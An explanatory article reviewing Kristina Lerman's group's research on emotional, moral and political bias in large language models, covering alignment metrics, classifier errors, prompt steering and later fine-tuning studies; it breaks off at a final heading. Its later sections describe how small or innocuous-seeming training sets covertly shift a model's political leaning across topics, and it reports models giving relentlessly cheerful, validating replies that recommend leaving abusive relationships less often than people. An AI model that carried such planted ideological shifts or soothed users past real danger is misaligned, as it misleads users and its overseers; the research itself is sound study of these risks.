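# Kristina Lerman's studies of emotional, moral and political bias in large language models

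## How do the researchers measure a language model's emotional and moral tone?

Kristina Lerman is a computational social scientist who studies emotion, politics and attention on social media. In a series of papers from 2024 onward, she and her students applied the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They studied the feelings, morals and politics in the text these programs produce when a user asks them to write about a divisive subject.

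Lerman trained as a physicist and now works at Indiana University's Luddy School. She spent the previous 27 years at the University of Southern California (USC), according to Luddy's profile page, *Kristina Lerman*, and wrote her first papers on language models there. Zihao He, first author of the 2024 study of emotional tone, reports completing a doctorate under Lerman in February 2025 and now working as a research scientist at Meta. The study used tools that the other two co-authors had already built, Siyi Guo's classifier of moral language and Ashwin Rao's method for inferring the politics of Twitter users. Lerman still studies emotion. The abstract of her February 2026 lecture at Indiana, CNetS's *Kristina Lerman Talk* (2026), describes social media as "an emotional ecosystem" and draws on the same kind of emotion-detecting software.

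### From opinions to tone

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a vast amount of writing, most of it from the internet. This produces a base model. They then train it further on instructions and suitable replies, often with people rating the answers, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Opinions and habits of tone can enter at either stage, from the people who wrote the text, the raters, or the developers' own decisions. Lerman's group uses "bias" to mean any systematic statistical tendency of this sort, not unfairness or prejudice.

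The group's work started from a comparison of opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to each question's options with the distribution of answers from the American public, or from any of 60 demographic groups. The score for a question is one minus the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That distance measures how far probability has to move along the ordered options to turn one distribution into the other, so a near miss lowers the score less than an answer at the opposite end of the scale. The models were about as far from American groups as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Asking a model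 to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) call a match of this kind positional alignment. They object that two people can hold the same position in very different moods. They give two statements in favour of masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one, the speaker praises every mask as a mark of honour and of love for the community; in the other, the speaker mourns the dead and blames people who don't wear masks. A survey would record both as supporting masks. He, Guo and colleagues define affect as the emotions and moral sentiments that a text expresses, and affective alignment as how closely the affect of a model's text matches that of a group of people writing on the same topic.

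They expect the difference to matter in tasks that call for judgement. For example, a moderation model whose moral tone is close to that of conservatives might allow a comment saying that mask-wearing is a personal choice and not a public duty, while a model closer to liberals might flag it. He also told Cohen (2024), in *Not Feeling It*, a news item from the USC institute where the group worked, that a tone that matches people's expectations builds trust. But the paper does not recommend maximising affective alignment, and its appendix says too much of it could do harm in diplomacy, courts and news reporting.

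### Tweets from people and from models

For the human side of the comparison, He and colleagues used two existing collections of American tweets. One contains 270 million tweets about COVID-19, posted by 2.1 million users between January 2020 and December 2021. The other covers abortion and the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights, and contains about 12 million tweets posted by roughly a million users between January 2022 and January 2023.

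The researchers inferred these users' politics from the news sites they linked to, using political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. A user who shared mostly left-leaning outlets counted as a liberal. The method suits these collections because their tweets often link to news. However, it limits the study's "liberals" and "conservatives" to people who share news on Twitter, who are probably more engaged, and perhaps angrier, than the average voter on either side.

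Within each collection, the researchers chose five issues, such as masking or fetal rights, and found relevant tweets using keywords from Wikipedia. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then sorted the keywords into narrower sub-topics, and the researchers checked the result by hand. This produced 26 sub-topics for COVID-19, including "COVID-19 mask mandates and policies", and 24 for abortion. The researchers had models write only on sub-topics with at least 1,000 tweets from each side, which by the paper's counts excludes two from each list. The two sides differ greatly in volume, with mask mandates, for example, drawing 323,600 liberal tweets and 77,570 conservative ones. This imbalance does not directly distort the results because the method compares proportions, not totals, but the conservative figures for the smallest sub-topics are based on little more than a thousand tweets.

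The model-written tweets came from 36 models, 24 of them base models and 12 instruction-tuned, up to GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. Each model wrote 2,000 tweets on each sub-topic. Because small changes in wording can change what a model writes, the researchers wrote ten prompts and drew one at random for each tweet. They asked instruction-tuned models, for instance, to share their thoughts on the topic in a tweet. They gave base models, which only continue text, the opening of a sentence that reports what a tweet on the topic says. Any difference between the two kinds of model may therefore reflect the prompts as well as the training. The researchers also used a second set of prompts that asked for the tweet of a liberal or a conservative, a method they call steering.

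### Two classifiers

The researchers had millions of tweets, too many to read by hand, so they used a classifier called SpanEmo to detect emotions in them. Alhuzali and Ananiadou (2021), in *SpanEmo*, built it on BERT, a small language model from Google that researchers commonly adapt for sorting text. BERT receives the tweet together with the names of eleven emotions (joy, love, trust, optimism, anticipation, surprise, anger, fear, disgust, sadness and pessimism) and returns a score for each. A tweet can score high on several emotions at once, and the training penalises the classifier when it ranks an absent emotion above one that is present.

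Alhuzali and Ananiadou trained the English version of SpanEmo on 6,838 labelled tweets and tested it on 3,259 others. It reached a micro-F1 of 0.713, the figure that He and colleagues cite. F1 combines precision (how many of the tweets flagged as angry really are) with recall (how many of the angry tweets the classifier flags). Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all emotions, so common emotions affect it most. The macro-F1, which averages the separate F1 scores for each emotion, was only 0.578, so SpanEmo evidently scores well below 0.713 on some emotions.

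The group measured moral tone with its own classifier, DAMF. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023) describes the classifier, which is based on moral foundations theory. The theory sorts moral concern into five dimensions: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation. Labelled examples of moral language are scarce and come from very different sources, so the researchers pooled four collections: tweets on protests, an election and a hurricane; tweets on COVID-19; tweets by members of Congress; and news articles. During training, a second network predicts which collection a text came from, while BERT learns to represent texts in a way that makes this prediction fail. This is meant to keep what moral language has in common across sources. On a hand-labelled sample of the COVID-19 tweets in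 the affect study, DAMF scored an F1 of 0.71.

### From scores to one number

He and colleagues averaged the classifier scores by emotion and by moral foundation, which gave each side, and each model, a profile on every sub-topic. For a model *f*, a group of people *g* and topics *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, affective alignment is

$$S_T(f,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\mathrm{JSD}\big(\hat D(t_i),\,D(t_i)\big)\right)$$

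where *D̂* is the profile of the model's tweets, *D* that of the people's tweets, and JSD the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. To get this distance for two profiles *P* and *Q*, take their midpoint *M*, which is the average of the two, emotion by emotion. Then compute how far each profile diverges from the midpoint, as the sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) over the emotions, and likewise for *Q*. The distance is the square root of the mean of these two sums. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0, for identical profiles, to 1, for profiles with nothing in common, and alignment runs the other way.

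An invented example with three emotions shows the scale.

| | Anger | Optimism | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Conservatives | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The midpoint between the model and the liberals is 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The liberals diverge from it by 0.280 and the model by 0.284. The mean of these divergences is 0.282, and its square root is 0.53. Subtracting this from 1 gives an alignment of 0.47. The same steps give an alignment of 0.41 between the model and the conservatives, and 0.91 between the liberals and the conservatives.

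No one knows in advance what counts as a good score, so He and colleagues use that last number, the alignment between liberals and conservatives, as the partisan baseline. If a model matches liberals less well than conservatives do, the researchers count its alignment as weak. The invented model falls far below this baseline. It also aligns slightly more with liberals (0.47) than with conservatives (0.41), although it has expressed no opinion, because it is cheerful and the liberals in the example are a little less angry than the conservatives. Affective alignment measures similarity of tone, so a model can lean toward one side without expressing any political view.

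For the emotion scores, He and colleagues also weight the profiles using the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel, which arranges emotions in a circle with related ones side by side. Without this weighting, the formula treats a swap of joy for love as no better than a swap of joy for sadness. Proximity on the wheel ranges from 0 for opposite emotions to 1 for emotions at the same point. Joy has a proximity of 0.875 to love, 0.5 to anger and 0 to sadness. Multiplying a profile by the table of proximities spreads each emotion's share over its neighbours.

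The correction is sensible in principle, but it has a large effect on the numbers. If we apply the paper's full table to the example, set the other eight emotions to zero, and rescale the results to sum to one, the two camps align at 0.98 instead of 0.91. The model's scores rise to 0.77 with both camps, and the gap between those scores nearly disappears. One reason is that anger is, surprisingly, closer to optimism on the wheel (0.625) than to sadness (0.5), so the weighting reduces the contrast between an angry public and an optimistic model. He and colleagues had no comparable map of the moral foundations and left those scores unweighted, so the sizes of the emotional and moral scores can't be compared.

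### Do the classifier's errors cancel out?

Zihao He and colleagues concede that their classifiers are imperfect. They argue that this matters little because the same classifier scores both human and generated tweets, and they look only at the differences between the two.

The argument holds only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both collections. Suppose a fifth of the tweets in each collection are truly angry, and the classifier catches 80% of those but also flags 25% of the calm ones. It will report 36% anger for both people and the model, which is far too high but correctly shows no difference between them. If it instead flags 60% of the calm tweets in one collection and 25% in the other, it will report 64% anger in the first and 36% in the second, a 28-point gap caused entirely by classifier error.

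Those two false-positive rates come from a test of SpanEmo by Lerman's own group. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied how emotion classifiers handle African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own regular grammar, such as "be" for habitual action. They scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles County, posted between 2010 and 2014, for density of AAVE features. They then selected 875 of these tweets, about half of them dense in AAVE, and had 12 people rate tweets from this set for seven emotions. Three of the raters were African American speakers of AAVE. For the AAVE-dense tweets, the researchers based the correct answers only on these three raters' judgements, reasoning that members of a community read its tone best.

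SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of cases on tweets closer to General American English and in 60% on AAVE-dense tweets. Its average F1 across emotions was 0.45, well below the published figure. It also missed joy in AAVE at 1.8 times the rate in General American English. Part of the cause seems to be profanity, which the classifiers and the raters from outside the community treated as a sign of emotion more readily than the AAVE speakers did. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 but far larger than BERT, made fewer false detections of anger overall, but still made them 2.8 times as often on AAVE as on General American English. He et al. had suggested that future work use large language models to judge affect, but this result suggests that approach could have the same problem.

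The 25% and 60% figures can't be applied directly to the affect study. Dorn and colleagues used everyday tweets from one county, and most of the AAVE-dense ones had only two raters. The researchers also counted an emotion as present at a score of 0.05, a low threshold that makes false positives more likely. In the affect study, He and colleagues instead averaged scores over political tweets from a later decade. Neither study measured how much AAVE those political tweets contain, and Dorn and colleagues did not test any machine-written text.

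Their result undermines the assumption that a classifier errs at a constant rate whatever the style of the writing. Real tweets are full of slang, swearing and sarcasm, while instruction-tuned models tend to write clean, standard prose. If SpanEmo labels rough language as angry too often, human tweets look angrier than they are, and the models look less like people than they are. The partisan baseline would be less affected because both of its sides consist of human tweets, so the bias would count against the models in the comparison used to judge whether their alignment is weak. The effect on the political lean is harder to guess. Black Americans vote mostly Democratic, so mislabeling AAVE as angry would probably affect liberal tweets more, and a cheerful model would then seem less liberal than it should.

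DAMF's error rates may also differ between human and generated tweets. Guo and colleagues found that it scored between 0.26 and 0.43 on one large collection of tweets when it was trained without that collection. The human COVID-19 tweets in the affect study resemble its training data, but the generated tweets are a new kind of text for it. The accuracy figures that He and colleagues cite for both classifiers come from tweets by people. Hand-labelling a few hundred generated tweets alongside human ones on the same sub-topics would show whether the error rates are close enough to cancel when the two groups are compared.

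## Whose emotions and moral sentiments did the models express, and did prompting change this?

Nearly all of the 36 models fell below the partisan baseline, meaning that their tweets differed more in tone from both liberals' and conservatives' tweets than the two sides' tweets differed from each other. Although He and colleagues report this mainly for emotions, the moral scores follow a similar pattern. Classifier errors may exaggerate the gap, but it appeared on both COVID-19 and abortion.

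Instruction tuning does not seem to have helped. GPT-3.5, one of the most advanced models in the study, matched the emotional tone of Twitter users less closely than the base models did.

The models' political leaning depended on the issue. On COVID-19, every model's tone was closer to liberals' than to conservatives', and the difference was statistically significant. On abortion, some models leaned slightly towards liberals and others towards conservatives, but the differences were not significant.

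He and colleagues suggest that the training data explain this contrast. COVID-19 was new, and much of the early writing about it appeared on social media, where liberal views dominate. Americans have argued about *Roe v. Wade* for decades, and in many places besides social media, so the models may have learned from a more even mix of views. The researchers did not examine any training data to test this hypothesis.

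The researchers' own tweet counts were no more balanced for abortion than for COVID-19. Liberals posted about 2.05 million tweets on "abortion rights and access" and conservatives about 71,000, a ratio of 29 to 1, compared with roughly 4 to 1 for mask mandates. Conservatives posted more on a few sub-topics, such as the debate over fetal rights, but for the hypothesis to hold, text from outside social media must have outweighed the imbalance on Twitter. Comparing models trained before the pandemic with models trained after it would test the hypothesis more directly.

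### Asking for a liberal or a conservative tweet

He and colleagues then tried to steer the models by asking for a tweet written as a liberal or a conservative would write it. In some prompts they wrote "Democrat" or "Republican" instead, in case the models were sensitive to the choice of word.

Steering failed on almost all the base models, whose scores were nearly the same whichever side the prompt named. The researchers concede that better prompts might have worked, and they limit the rest of their analysis to the 12 instruction-tuned models.

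On COVID-19, steering improved the match with the intended group for 8 of these 12 models. In these eight, the tone moved closer to both liberals and conservatives, whichever group the prompt named, and the conservative prompt produced the larger gain. Nearly all the models still fell below the partisan baseline, and GPT-3.5 was the furthest from both sides. All 12 remained closer to liberals even when the prompt asked for a conservative, and this lean barely changed in size. On abortion, most models also improved, but by less, and some hardly changed.

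Asking a model to answer as a conservative could make it sound more like a liberal. Zihao He and colleagues suggest this is because any political label moves the model towards political language, which both sides use. They also think liberal steering could improve the match less because the models already matched liberals better. Their closer look at one sub-topic, mask mandates, points to a simpler reason.

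### A liberal tone or a cheerful one?

The researchers compared people's tweets about mask mandates with tweets written by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta. With the default prompt, both models expressed far more optimism than people did, and far less anger and disgust. Their tweets also scored higher than the human tweets on care and loyalty, and lower on harm and subversion. The models' tweets were concentrated in fewer emotions than people's were.

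Liberal steering changed little of this. Conservative steering made the models' emotions somewhat less positive and more negative, which brought the mix closer to that of both liberals and conservatives. He et al. conclude that the models associate conservatives with negative feeling. They also suspect that developers train models to be relentlessly optimistic to avoid risk.

This suggests another explanation for the liberal lean, though it is an inference the study did not test. Like the invented model in the previous section, the real models may have sat closer to liberals on COVID-19 only because their tone was cheerful and liberals wrote about the pandemic somewhat less angrily than conservatives did. The lean would then be weak evidence of the models' politics.

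The lean could persist under steering even if this reading is correct, because making a model less cheerful can bring it closer to both groups at once. The invented model aligned at 0.47 with liberals and 0.41 with conservatives. If a prompt moved its profile halfway to that of the conservatives, to 0.35 anger, 0.475 optimism and 0.175 sadness, its alignment would rise to 0.75 with liberals and 0.70 with conservatives. The gap between the two scores would hardly change, going from 0.055 to 0.053. Both groups' profiles lie in roughly the same direction from the model's, so the model approaches both by about the same amount and stays closer to the liberals' profile until it reaches it.

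So a model whose output is merely too cheerful can reproduce the main steering results on COVID-19, in which steering improves the match with both sides but a liberal lean remains even under a conservative prompt. This could also explain the abortion results. Those tweets date from 2022 and January 2023, around the time the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, when liberals had good reason to be angry. If the two sides were about equally angry, cheerful output would be about equally far from both.

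This reading has two problems. First, the example leaves out the weighting by Plutchik's wheel, and that weighting nearly removes the gap between the two sides. Cheerfulness may therefore explain less of the lean in the weighted emotion scores than in the unweighted moral scores. Second, the mask-mandate comparison covers only two models, both instruction-tuned. The base models also leaned liberal on COVID-19, without the training that supposedly makes chat models optimistic. Plotting each model's lean on each sub-topic against the difference in anger between liberals and conservatives would help settle the question, because if tone explains the lean, the lean should reverse wherever liberals are angrier.

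The prompts may have contributed to the cheerfulness. One called for "a short message" on the topic that would suit a tweet, which sounds like a request for a public health notice. People usually tweet about mask mandates because something has annoyed or frightened them, whereas the models were responding to a researcher's request. A political label at least indicates that the writer has a side. Comparing the models' tweets with those of health agencies as well as ordinary users would show how much of the mismatch comes from this difference in genre.

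The study is also limited to two issues, two political groups and one American platform. He and colleagues note that the models' default tone might match some other group better, and Cohen reports that the team planned to look at race, age and culture.

### When is a close match desirable?

A perfect score would require a model to reproduce the anger and disgust of political Twitter, which few people would want from a chatbot, so He and colleagues say the right degree of affective alignment depends on context. They think close alignment would help in mental health support, where responding to a user's feelings could improve treatment, and in teaching, where a model could adapt to a student's mood. They oppose it in court, where an overly empathetic model could slant the facts or arguments, and in news reporting, where it could bias coverage. In a negotiation, close alignment might make a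 model less able to hold a firm position.

The group a model should match also depends on where it is used. They think a model on a global platform should not favour any one group's emotional norms, while one used by a local mental health service should suit the community it serves. They also list election campaigns as a beneficial use, arguing that messages matching voters' feelings communicate better. This is more doubtful, since a message that matches voters' anger could also increase it.

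The study tested none of these uses. Evidence from a related setting suggests that a sympathetic tone is not enough for good support. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek v3.2, 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum and compared their replies with the highest-voted human comment on each post. The human advice contained about five times as much language urging action as language validating feelings, while the models' advice contained about four times as much validating language as language urging action.

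The difference persisted on posts where users agreed most. In 153 posts, at least 70% of the qualifying human comments used language about leaving the relationship, often because of abuse or threats to safety. On these high-consensus posts, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. Reddit's voting rewards blunt advice, so van Nuenen does not treat the human comments as correct. Even so, a model can identify a harmful situation and respond warmly without telling the user to leave.

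### Do newer models sound more like people?

No one appears to have repeated the affect measurement on newer models, so we can't say whether they score better. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine parts of the same question with other methods.

The positive tone seems to have lasted. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 and two DeepSeek models, play groups of characters in a chatroom. They scored the messages with VADER, a standard tool for rating how positive a text is, and compared them with two collections of human chats. The models were significantly more positive than the people, except that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, did not differ significantly from people in one of the collections.

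Bian and colleagues also looked for a cause in two datasets of preferred and rejected answers, of the kind developers use to train chat models. The preferred answers were more positive in both. This supports the suspicion that training makes models optimistic, although it is only a correlation. The human chats were also between paid volunteers who discussed set topics or played assigned characters, and such chats are probably friendlier than political tweets.

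However, models do not always remove negative feeling. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models revising argumentative essays increased positive language by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%, while human revisions typically changed each emotion by less than 5%. Models may behave quite differently when revising someone else's argument than when writing a tweet from scratch.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) also found a contrast between base and instruction-tuned models in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, then trained a classifier to tell the replies from human ones. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Base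 models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. Toxicity was among the most useful clues in nearly every case, and positive emotion, affection and optimism were among the topics that most often differed.

Describing the user made little difference, and sometimes made detection easier. Examples worked better. Including ten of the user's earlier replies cut the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2–6%, and adding relevant past posts cut it by a further 2–10%. This may help explain why steering had so little effect in 2024, since "liberal" and "conservative" are even less detailed than the descriptions Pagan and colleagues used.

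Examples can also make a model exaggerate users' politics. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families imitate 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 American election. One condition gave the model only a score for the user's political leaning, and the other gave it the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets. With only the score, DeepSeek wrote a recognisably Republican reply for Republican users about 45% of the time. With the profile and tweets, this rose to 95%. But for neutral users, the share of its replies that were neutral fell from 71% to 13%.

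Prompting also changed the tone of the replies. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic by the researchers' measure. Models given only the political score wrote few toxic replies, much like the 2024 models with their cheerful tone. The Gemini models exceeded the human rate once they were given the past tweets. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured users on both sides, but right-leaning users more, which resembles the link between conservatives and negative emotion in the earlier study.

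In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). He compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from an earlier study. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. In moral foundations theory, this is a liberal pattern. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models' ratings were further from the human ratings.

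The loyalty result is the opposite of what He and colleagues found on mask mandates, where the models' tweets contained more loyalty than people's. The findings are compatible because He and colleagues measured the language models use, while Kirgis measured their verdicts. A tweet urging everyone to pull together would score high on loyalty, however the same model judges an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but he did not test this. His design also can't show which stage of training produced the differences.

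Political positions vary by topic too. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters by giving the models the same bills, cases and survey questions. The models were moderate on average because their strong positions on different topics cancelled out. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. The contrast between COVID-19 and abortion in the affect study is another reason not to infer a general political lean from a few topics.

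OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's own test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from an emotionally charged liberal version to an equally charged conservative one. Another model grades the answers for five faults, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the earlier models GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. The models were close to neutral on mildly worded questions, and charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

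These figures come from OpenAI, which makes the models, and the grader was a version of GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested. The test also uses a different standard of good behaviour. One of the five faults is "user escalation", in which the answer mirrors and amplifies the political stance of the question. OpenAI allows a model to mirror a user's tone, but counts it as bias when charged language reinforces the user's side, so a model that answered an angry partisan in equally angry partisan language could score well on affective alignment and badly on OpenAI's test.

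## How much training does it take to shift a model's political leaning?

Steering changes only the prompt, while fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. Lerman's group tried fine-tuning first with millions of partisan tweets, and then with about a thousand short answers to political questions.

### Millions of partisan tweets

He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on tweets from about a million American users. The data included 4.7 million tweets each from liberals and conservatives, posted between January 2019 and April 2020. Users' politics were inferred from the accounts they followed. Each training example paired an instruction, such as a request for a conservative perspective on Obama, with a real tweet from that side. A single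 model therefore learned to write as either side, depending on the instruction.

The researchers then had the model write 1,000 tweets on each of 16 issues and compared them with real tweets about COVID-19 and abortion and with tweets by members of Congress. The abortion tweets and most of the COVID-19 tweets were newer than the training data, so the model had to predict each side's reactions. GPT-3.5 labelled each tweet's stance as positive, negative or neutral, and the group's usual classifiers scored emotions and moral language.

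The main measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) from the affective alignment score, but with the model's profile as *P* and people's profile in place of the midpoint *M*. Identical profiles score 0, and there is no upper limit. Against the invented liberals from the first section, the invented cheerful model scores 0.84 and the invented conservatives score 0.02, using natural logarithms.

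Compared with untuned Llama 2, the fine-tuned model came closer to people's moral language in all 22 comparisons and to their emotions in 20 of 22. On bodily autonomy in the abortion debate, for example, its emotional divergence from liberals fell from 1.90 to 0.29. Fine-tuning was less reliable for stance. The model came closer in 9 of 10 comparisons on COVID-19, but moved further away in 15 of 22 on abortion and the Congress topics. On fetal personhood, for example, its stance divergence from conservatives rose from 0.09 to 0.55.

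A second measure, accuracy, is the share of classes in which the model's liberal and conservative tweets differ in the same direction as people's. For example, if conservatives' tweets are angrier than liberals', the model's should be too. Accuracy on moral language rose on 9 of 11 issues and fell on none. Some of the other figures must be errors, because accuracy across three stance classes can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, yet the paper lists values such as 0.80 and 0.90 for COVID-19, most of them identical to the moral scores. Among the stance and emotion figures that are arithmetically possible, accuracy fell six times and rose three times. Training made the model sound much more like political Twitter but did not reliably teach it how the two sides differ.

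### A thousand answers on one topic

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used far less data. They started with 664 of the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and had GPT-4 write more to reach about 6,000. The questions cover crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, in under 100 words and without naming the leaning. For example, the left-leaning answer on 3D-printed guns supports a ban because the weapons are untraceable, while the right-leaning answer supports allowing them, with some regulation, on constitutional grounds.

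The researchers scored a model by having it answer the questions on a topic and having GPT-4 label each answer left, right or neutral. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). On science, untuned GPT-3.5 gave 4.8% right-leaning and 56.5% left-leaning answers, for a score of −0.517. After fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about race, the model gave 40.5% right-leaning and 6.0% left-leaning answers on science, which raised its score by 0.862 to 0.345.

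The same calculation, applied to the shares in the paper's appendix, gives the following scores for each topic before and after training on right-leaning answers about race.

| Topic tested | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | 0.83 | −0.06 | 0.39 |
| Economy | −0.78 | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gender | −0.85 | 0.45 | −0.78 | 0.12 |
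| Immigration | −0.29 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Race | −0.82 | 0.69 | −0.83 | 0.51 |
| Science | −0.52 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

All four untuned models in the study, which also included Alpaca-7B and Mistral-7B, leaned left overall. Llama-2-7B scored close to zero on guns, immigration and science because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancelled out. On immigration, 50% leaned left and 48% leaned right. The test prompt probably made neutral answers less common, because it asked for an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology", although it allowed a neutral one. The untuned scores therefore show which side a model tends to take when asked for a political position, which may differ from how it answers an ordinary user.

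The spread to other topics is the study's most important result. Before training on one topic, the researchers removed questions that GPT-3.5 classed as relevant to any of the other five, so direct training on those topics should not explain the spread. The right-leaning answers were also mild. GPT-4 classed only 53% of those on race as right-leaning, and most of the rest as neutral.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is easier to manipulate than Llama-2-7B, and that larger models are more vulnerable in general. The table supports the first claim for right-leaning training, where GPT-3.5 shifted more on every topic. After left-leaning training on race, however, Llama-2-7B shifted more on every topic except guns, because it started closer to balance and had more room to shift left. The evidence for the claim about size is even weaker, because the researchers compared only four models,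 which differed in many ways besides size, and Llama-2-13B shifted less than Llama-2-7B in some tests.

### How few examples are enough?

Fine-tuning on 100 examples can be enough to shift a model's political leaning, depending on the topic and the direction. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on answers about gender and tested it on the economy, race and immigration. With 100 left-leaning examples, its scores on the economy and race approached −1, and its score on immigration fell to about −0.7. With 100 right-leaning examples, it moved clearly to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration.

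They also mixed 1,000 partisan answers into about 52,000 general-purpose training examples. Partisan answers made up only about 2% of the data, but the model's political leaning still shifted substantially. A large amount of ordinary data therefore does not cancel the effect, though this result does not show that fewer partisan examples would work, since the model still saw all 1,000.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a similar spread in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They fine-tuned it on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that favoured either free markets or intervention. Its answers on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as holiday planning shifted in the same political direction as the training answers. They also fine-tuned it on 50 answers giving workplace advice in the style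 of a human resources consultant who explains individual problems in structural terms. This moved it left about 90% as far as the pro-intervention economics answers did.

Mixing in an equal amount of general data reduced the political shift more here than the much larger dilution did in the 2024 study. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one differed significantly from the original on only 2 of 10 categories. Training also had a smaller effect on Google's Gemma-3 12B, so the amount needed varies between models.

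### Did the models learn opinions or a style?

GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so the fine-tuned models might have learned phrases that GPT-4 classifies as partisan, without any broader change in the positions they express. Chen and colleagues raise this objection and offer several replies.

They gave the fine-tuned models the political compass test, an online questionnaire with 62 human-written statements. The test's algorithm placed each model on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left, and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right, whichever topic they had been trained on.

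The researchers also used Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to rate the answers to the same statements. In its ratings, right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the topic. For Llama-2-7B, the rightward shifts were only 0.03 to 0.34, although its leftward shifts were at least 0.52. The objection therefore has some merit for Llama-2-7B, whose move to the right looked much larger on questions in the style of the training data.

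Three human annotators agreed well with GPT-4's labels, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.70 and 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.82 for Llama-2-70B as a judge and 0.68 for Claude. This supports GPT-4's labels but does not answer the objection, because a person can recognise a partisan style too. The annotators also labelled answers GPT-4 had written for the dataset, not answers from the fine-tuned models.

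Later work weakens the evidence from the political compass. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, half of them political. The models' scores changed significantly in most cases, and about as often after non-political training as after political training. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found something similar after training Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 answers naming a favourite sports team. One version learned to prefer teams from the American South, and another learned to prefer teams from coastal states. Both then gave ratings on political questions that were quite different from the original model's but similar to each other, and neither moved clearly to the left or right. Terry suggests that the models may just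 have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

A change in score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model's political leaning has changed. But general disruption from fine-tuning would not explain why, in the 2024 study, training on left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same questions moved a model in opposite directions.

Graham and colleagues provide the best evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, because some of their tests needed no judge. The same pattern of shifts appeared when GPT-4.1 had to choose between two options by letter. On Santurkar and colleagues' survey questions, however, the effect was small, with the partisan score moving from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Part of the learning also seems to be loose association, since the right-leaning models became more likely to choose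 a right turn at a fork in the road.

### Why did training work where steering failed?

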